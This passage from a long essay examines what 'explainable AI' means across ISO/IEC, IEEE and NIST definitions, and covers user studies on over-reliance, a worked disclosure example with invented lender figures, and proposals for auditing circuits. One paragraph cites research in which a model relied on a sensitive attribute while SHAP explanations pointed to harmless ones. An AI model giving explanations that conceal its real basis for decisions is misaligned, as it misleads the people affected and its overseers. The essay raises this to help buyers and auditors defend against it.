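If Theta had been right nine times out of ten, the same rates would give 62.7% without explanations and 72.1% with them. Explanations may therefore help someone who uses a good chatbot to settle an argument. But a loan officer whose job is to catch the system's mistakes would catch fewer of them with explanations.

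People agreed less with wrong answers when sources were provided, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. Explanations that contradicted themselves also reduced agreement. For example, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When the explanation for a wrong answer contained a contradiction like this, agreement was 69.7%, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest pointing out such contradictions to users. Users can spot a mistake more easily from an explanation that contains checkable facts than from a list of feature attributions.

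*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a later experiment in which 208 participants checked facts with an AI system and could open the documents it had used. They overwhelmingly named those documents as their most useful source of information, whether or not they had seen an explanation and whether or not the system was right. Participants who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations more, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the documents.

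Neither neutral nor persuasive explanations significantly changed how accurately people made predictions in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). The 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether somebody earned above a threshold. They all saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw an explanation that was neutral, fairly persuasive or extremely persuasive. Neutral explanations made people follow the model more often, apparently including when it was wrong. Extremely persuasive ones had less effect on how often people followed the model, perhaps because people found the exaggeration suspicious, but they slowed people down.

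Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants doing a difficult task were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence still rose after they saw the explanation. The study had only about 27 participants, judging by its statistics, so it is weak evidence alone, but its result agrees with the larger studies.

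Explanations have helped people in some studies. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Leichtmann and others at a public art festival, where explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms. They also cite a study by Martens and others in which people understood a model's reasoning much better from stories based on SHAP values than from the raw values. In earlier work, Marusich and colleagues themselves found that people made better decisions when they were told how uncertain a prediction was than when they were given the prediction alone. This information is similar to the confidence indicator that users in the stakeholder survey missed most.

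Understanding how a model uses its inputs seems to help people make decisions with it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who scored higher on an objective test of this understanding also made better decisions with the AI's help. But the explanation tools in that study also increased trust and over-reliance, and people who felt they understood the system did not always understand it. This is a reason to be careful with research that only asks people how much they trust a system. Of the 90 studies that *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) reviewed, 60 measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, which can't show whether the system deserved that trust.

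The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 addresses these problems in an annex on concerns and limitations, with headings for confirmation bias, over-interpretation, misinterpretation, information overload and excessive persuasion. The annex is informative, meaning it sets no requirements, so a supplier can follow the rest of the document and ignore the annex. A buyer could still use the headings as a list of questions, starting with whether the supplier has tested its explanations on people.

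### Mistakes, ambiguity and deceit

Most of the inflated claims here can be read as honest. California's legislators used "transparency" in a sense that many standards writers would accept. Researchers who write that the AI Act mandates explainability, and suppliers who present a model's stated reasoning as its reasons, may also mean something narrower than their readers think. The practitioners whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed didn't agree on what the words meant, which is direct evidence of this kind of confusion.

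The Andreessen Horowitz claim is harder to excuse as ambiguous, because it was false in the sense its authors meant. But Carmack's later comments suggest that at least one signatory was careless rather than dishonest. Whoever drafted the sentence may have known it was false or may have believed it. Proving deceit would take evidence such as an internal message, or a company's continued use of a claim after its own engineers had corrected it.

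A dishonest vendor could deliberately make a model's explanations misleading. Sengupta and colleagues cite research in which a model based its decisions on a sensitive attribute while SHAP attributed them to harmless ones. The research doesn't show that any vendor has done this. A buyer who is worried about it should ask for tests on the model itself, because the explanations will look fine.

Enforcement is easier when a claim includes a number. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records and had advertised a very low rate of "severe hallucinations". The state alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate, and the company denied wrongdoing. The settlement required Pieces, if it advertised such figures, either to explain how it defined and calculated them or to have an independent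 auditor back them up. The case was about accuracy. An enforcer bringing a similar case over the word "explainable" would first have to establish what the vendor had promised, and the vendor could choose from at least two ISO/IEC definitions.

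## Can the definitions be brought together?

Anyone who wants to hold a vendor to a claim that its system is "explainable" must first find out which definition the vendor meant. Standards committees could make this unnecessary by agreeing on one broad meaning, or by keeping several meanings and labelling each. Vendors could also state their claims in full instead of using the word "explainable" alone.

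### One broad term

In the published TS 6254, ISO/IEC say that their concept of explainability is broader than some people's and narrower than others'. It includes tools for analysing and visualising a model, but not transparency or AI literacy. They add that some people call the same concept "interpretability" and that the document doesn't distinguish between the two.

A term this broad helps suppliers find methods, but a buyer can't tell from it which kind of explanation she is paying for. It also ends the confusion only if everyone adopts it, and ISO and IEC haven't replaced the narrower definition in their own vocabulary.

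TS 6254 is more useful where it classifies explanations by properties such as the audience's expertise and the information's scope, completeness and depth. A supplier that described its explanations by these properties would tell a buyer far more than one that promised explainability "as defined by ISO".

### Labelled senses

Participants in the 2023 workshop proposed one sense of explainability for "policy" and another for "algorithms". Labelling separate senses in this way can work, as it does for the two senses of "black box" in TS 6254.

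The labels for explainability were harder to agree on. In AI Standards Hub's online discussion after the workshop, one participant found them too narrow and suggested "technical system" and "strategy" instead. The participant also asked why transparency had no policy sense. Smith, who was helping to develop the standards, preferred "AI system" to "algorithm". A procurement officer who missed the discussion would be unlikely to guess what any of these labels meant.

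People also tend to drop labels. A committee can print one in angle brackets after the word, but a salesperson who quotes the standard will probably leave it out. A label for a whole field also doesn't show disagreements within it, such as Rudin's with Jacovi and Goldberg. For "explainability" alone, the standards bodies would need at least four labels, two for ISO/IEC and one each for IEEE and NIST.

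### The claim in full

A full claim covers what somebody explains, to whom, on what evidence and with what known gaps. IEEE 7001 already works much like this, since an assessor records a level of transparency for each group of stakeholders, with the evidence for it. Winfield and colleagues doubt that any ethical value can have a universally accepted definition, so their working group settled for a workable one. They think an assessment is worth doing even for systems that score badly, and especially when it exposes gaps.

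A user level in the IEEE format can show that a system has a "why?" function. The format needs to add whether the function's answers are true and how many of the system's decisions they cover.

Suppose lender B advertises: "Our credit model is explainable." Last year it made 40,000 decisions, including 12,000 refusals, and it has now tested its letters. With invented figures, the full claim might be:

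| Line | Lender B's claim |
|---|---|
| What we explain | Why our system refused a particular application. We don't explain approvals or the system's general policy. |
| To whom | The applicant, by letter. In a trial, 41 of 50 applicants could restate the reasons in their own words. |
| How | After each refusal, a separate program looks for the entries on the form that lowered the score most. |
| Faithfulness | We picked 500 letters at random and changed the entries they named to acceptable values. The system then approved 390 of the applications (78%). When we instead changed the same number of entries that the letters didn't name, it approved 60 (12%). |
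| Share of behaviour covered | 10,200 of 40,000 decisions (25.5%) |
| Known gaps | We can't produce letters for 1,800 refused applicants who had no credit history. We don't know why 110 of the 500 refusals stood. Nobody has looked for mechanisms inside the network. |
| Who tested it | Our own staff, on the version now in use |

The 12% is there for comparison. If changing almost any entries reversed most refusals, the 78% would mean very little. The sample is also large enough to be informative, since the margin of error is about four percentage points either way:

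1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500) ≈ 0.036

Lender B would presumably rather advertise that it explains 85% of refusals (10,200 of 12,000) than 25.5% of all decisions. Either figure is fair to report if the lender states what it is counting. Few people ask why their loan was approved, but a regulator checking for favouritism might.

A dishonest lender could still choose a flattering test. The bank's misleading rule about low income, for example, scored 97% on behavioural accuracy. So the line on faithfulness has to describe the test as well as give the result.

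Researchers could use the same discipline. Orgad and colleagues write that the EU AI Act "mandates explainability for high-risk AI systems". They could write instead that, for certain decisions, a deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to an affected person who asks. The longer wording is harder to mistake for a duty to study a network's circuits.

### What an auditor would ask of a circuit

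Suppose researchers looked inside lender B's network and reported a circuit that lowers the score for certain postcodes. Their report couldn't yet count as evidence under a standard, because there is no agreed procedure for checking it. In their 2026 proposal, Lan and colleagues describe how the field might develop one.

Peer reviewers normally judge a paper before publication. Later criticisms, failed replications and small corrections often end up in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where an auditor is unlikely to find them. Lan and colleagues propose "continuous reviewing", in which researchers could attach these to a finding at any time on a shared platform. Users could also propose recurring lessons as guidelines and debate them with links to experiments. Software would track the evidence and assumptions behind each claim and warn anyone following the claim if an assumption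 turned out to be false.

They leave the actual guidelines to the community but give examples of what a circuit should satisfy. Applied to the postcode circuit, these would be:

- Behaviour preservation: when researchers route the network's computation through the circuit, it makes nearly the same decisions, within a tolerance they chose beforehand.
- Localisation: disturbing the circuit changes the postcode refusals, and disturbing other parts of the network doesn't.
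- Minimality: researchers can't remove any part of the circuit without making it noticeably worse at reproducing the behaviour.
- Robustness: the account still holds for applications unlike those in the study.

They suggest defining faithfulness as how closely the researchers' simplified account matches the network's behaviour when somebody intervenes in the network. This is a harder test than behavioural accuracy, which only compares decisions.

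Lan and colleagues also work through an imaginary audit. A model reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks, and a study claims that particular components do the reasoning. The auditors inspect the prompts, rerun part of the experiment with new random seeds and get similar results. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". They recalculate the effects using the difference between the model's scores for the two labels:

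Δℓ = z(urgent) − z(non-urgent)

Several components that had looked important now have almost no effect, or a negative one. This can happen because a language model also gives some probability to irrelevant words. If a component takes probability from those words and raises both labels from 20% to 40%, "urgent" becomes twice as likely but is still no more likely than the other label. The auditors will not accept the study as a basis for clinical decisions until the researchers repeat it with a better measure.

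The example makes a persuasive case for audits, but the auditors succeed only if they know which measure to distrust. Written guidelines would help people who lack the experience to know this. Lan and colleagues point to precedents in other fields, including the minimum information that biologists report about microarray experiments and a system that doctors use to grade the certainty of medical evidence.

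Before a standard could cite an audited circuit, someone would have to build the platform and attract users to it, and enough specialists would have to accept its guidelines. Someone would also have to govern the process and enforce the results. Auditors would need ways to check the methods themselves, and Lan and colleagues recommend using a collection of 86 small models whose circuits researchers already know. Exhaustive testing of the largest models may require too many resources, a problem they don't claim to have solved.

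Lan and colleagues want "living" guidelines that people can revise at any time, which also creates a drafting problem, because a company needs to know which requirements it has to meet. Under ISO/IEC's rules, when a standard gives a dated reference, only that edition applies. A committee could therefore cite a dated copy of the guidelines and update the reference later.

### Judging explanations by what people can do

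Lan and colleagues argue that even a method that works needs further checking, because somebody has to define "works" and a benchmark may turn out to be unlike real use. Orgad and colleagues centre their 2026 argument on practical results, but they want to measure those results carefully.

They call interpretability research actionable if it informs decisions that people wouldn't otherwise have made, for purposes outside interpretability. They judge it by how precisely researchers specify the action and how well they test it. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" is weak on both counts. As a strong example, they cite a study in which a team traced a robot's performance back to its training examples, removed the harmful ones, and got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data.

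This approach avoids much of the argument over words. If engineers can use the postcode finding to remove the rule, they needn't agree on whether the finding made the network interpretable. Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to name their audience, since a developer may need an analysis of individual training examples while an auditor needs a summary of the whole system.

Usefulness can't replace evidence of faithfulness, though. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system helped people make better decisions while revealing nothing about how it reached its answers. Orgad and colleagues treat usefulness, faithfulness and understandability as three separate properties. A full claim would benefit from an extra line on "what the reader can do with this", but lender B would still have to report its 78%.

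Some researchers object that nobody can predict which discoveries will become useful. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau's defence of curiosity-driven research and largely agree with it. They want the field to keep track of practical results without demanding them from every paper.

Orgad and colleagues are less optimistic about what regulators can expect. A regulator may want assurance that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, but they describe verifying this as "largely unsolved", even for models with public weights. A supplier should therefore report how it searched for such a mechanism and what it found, instead of claiming that there is none. For example, it could say "We looked for a postcode rule with these two methods and found none", which an auditor can check. The supplier of a large network probably can't support the broader claim that its model contains no postcode rule.

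### Reasons to leave the definitions alone

One objection to common definitions is that standards have to cover very different technologies. IEEE 7001 applies to vacuum cleaners, chatbots and loan systems, and Winfield and colleagues found it hard to write requirements general enough for all of them but precise enough to test. They hope that other committees will write versions for particular fields, such as vehicles and healthcare, that keep the general definitions but make them more precise. That seems sensible, but each version could also make the meanings diverge again. A full claim could have the same lines in every field, with different answers.

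Methods also change faster than standards do. TS 6254 was still an early draft at the workshop in January 2023, and ISO/IEC published it in September 2025. In between, researchers began using sparse autoencoders on very large models, and Google DeepMind's team reported disappointing results with them. Lan and colleagues reply that general approaches such as activation patching will last, as good programming habits have outlasted individual tools. They may be right about patching, but a standard doesn't have to depend on any method. A committee can require suppliers to report how often a refusal changes when they alter the stated reasons, and that test will still make sense after someone invents a better way to find the reasons.

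The needs of different audiences justify having several explanations more than they justify having several definitions. ISO/IEC observe that an end user can find the explanation of inner workings that a developer needs incomprehensible. Lender B could complete one claim for its applicants and another for its engineers. The faithfulness figures might differ, since an applicant's letter leaves out more than an engineer's report.

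It may also be too early to bring the definitions together. Lan and colleagues accept that their first guidelines would be imperfect, but expect the disagreements to become harder to organise as the field grows. They also want guidelines to set only minimum requirements, so researchers can still experiment.

People will keep using the short words despite these replies, because legislators need titles for their laws and advertisements have no room for seven lines. "Explainable" can do little harm as a heading if the full claim is underneath it.

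### Whether ISO/IEC are changing the definitions

In mid-2026, ISO/IEC still listed the 2022 edition of the vocabulary as the published one, with two amendments in progress. The draft of the first amendment, ISO/IEC (2025), covers generative AI and was open for voting from August to November 2025. It adds terms such as "large language model" and "prompt" to clauses 3.1, 3.3, 3.4 and 3.6, but nothing to clause 3.5, which defines transparency and explainability. ISO/IEC (2025) gives 17 March 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version.

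The second amendment could matter more, but ISO/IEC registered it in October 2025 without giving its scope. ISO/IEC have also been developing a separate vocabulary for AI in healthcare since August 2024. It may give the words more precise meanings for hospitals, or just add more definitions. Europe's planned standard on transparency could have either effect.

In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the group responsible for foundational standards plans to monitor terminology and assess a "possible revision of existing body of work" within 36 months. The plan lists the same assessment for five years and beyond. Neither entry mentions explainability or commits anyone to a revision, so a buyer signing a contract in 2027 will probably still have to specify which ISO/IEC definition applies.
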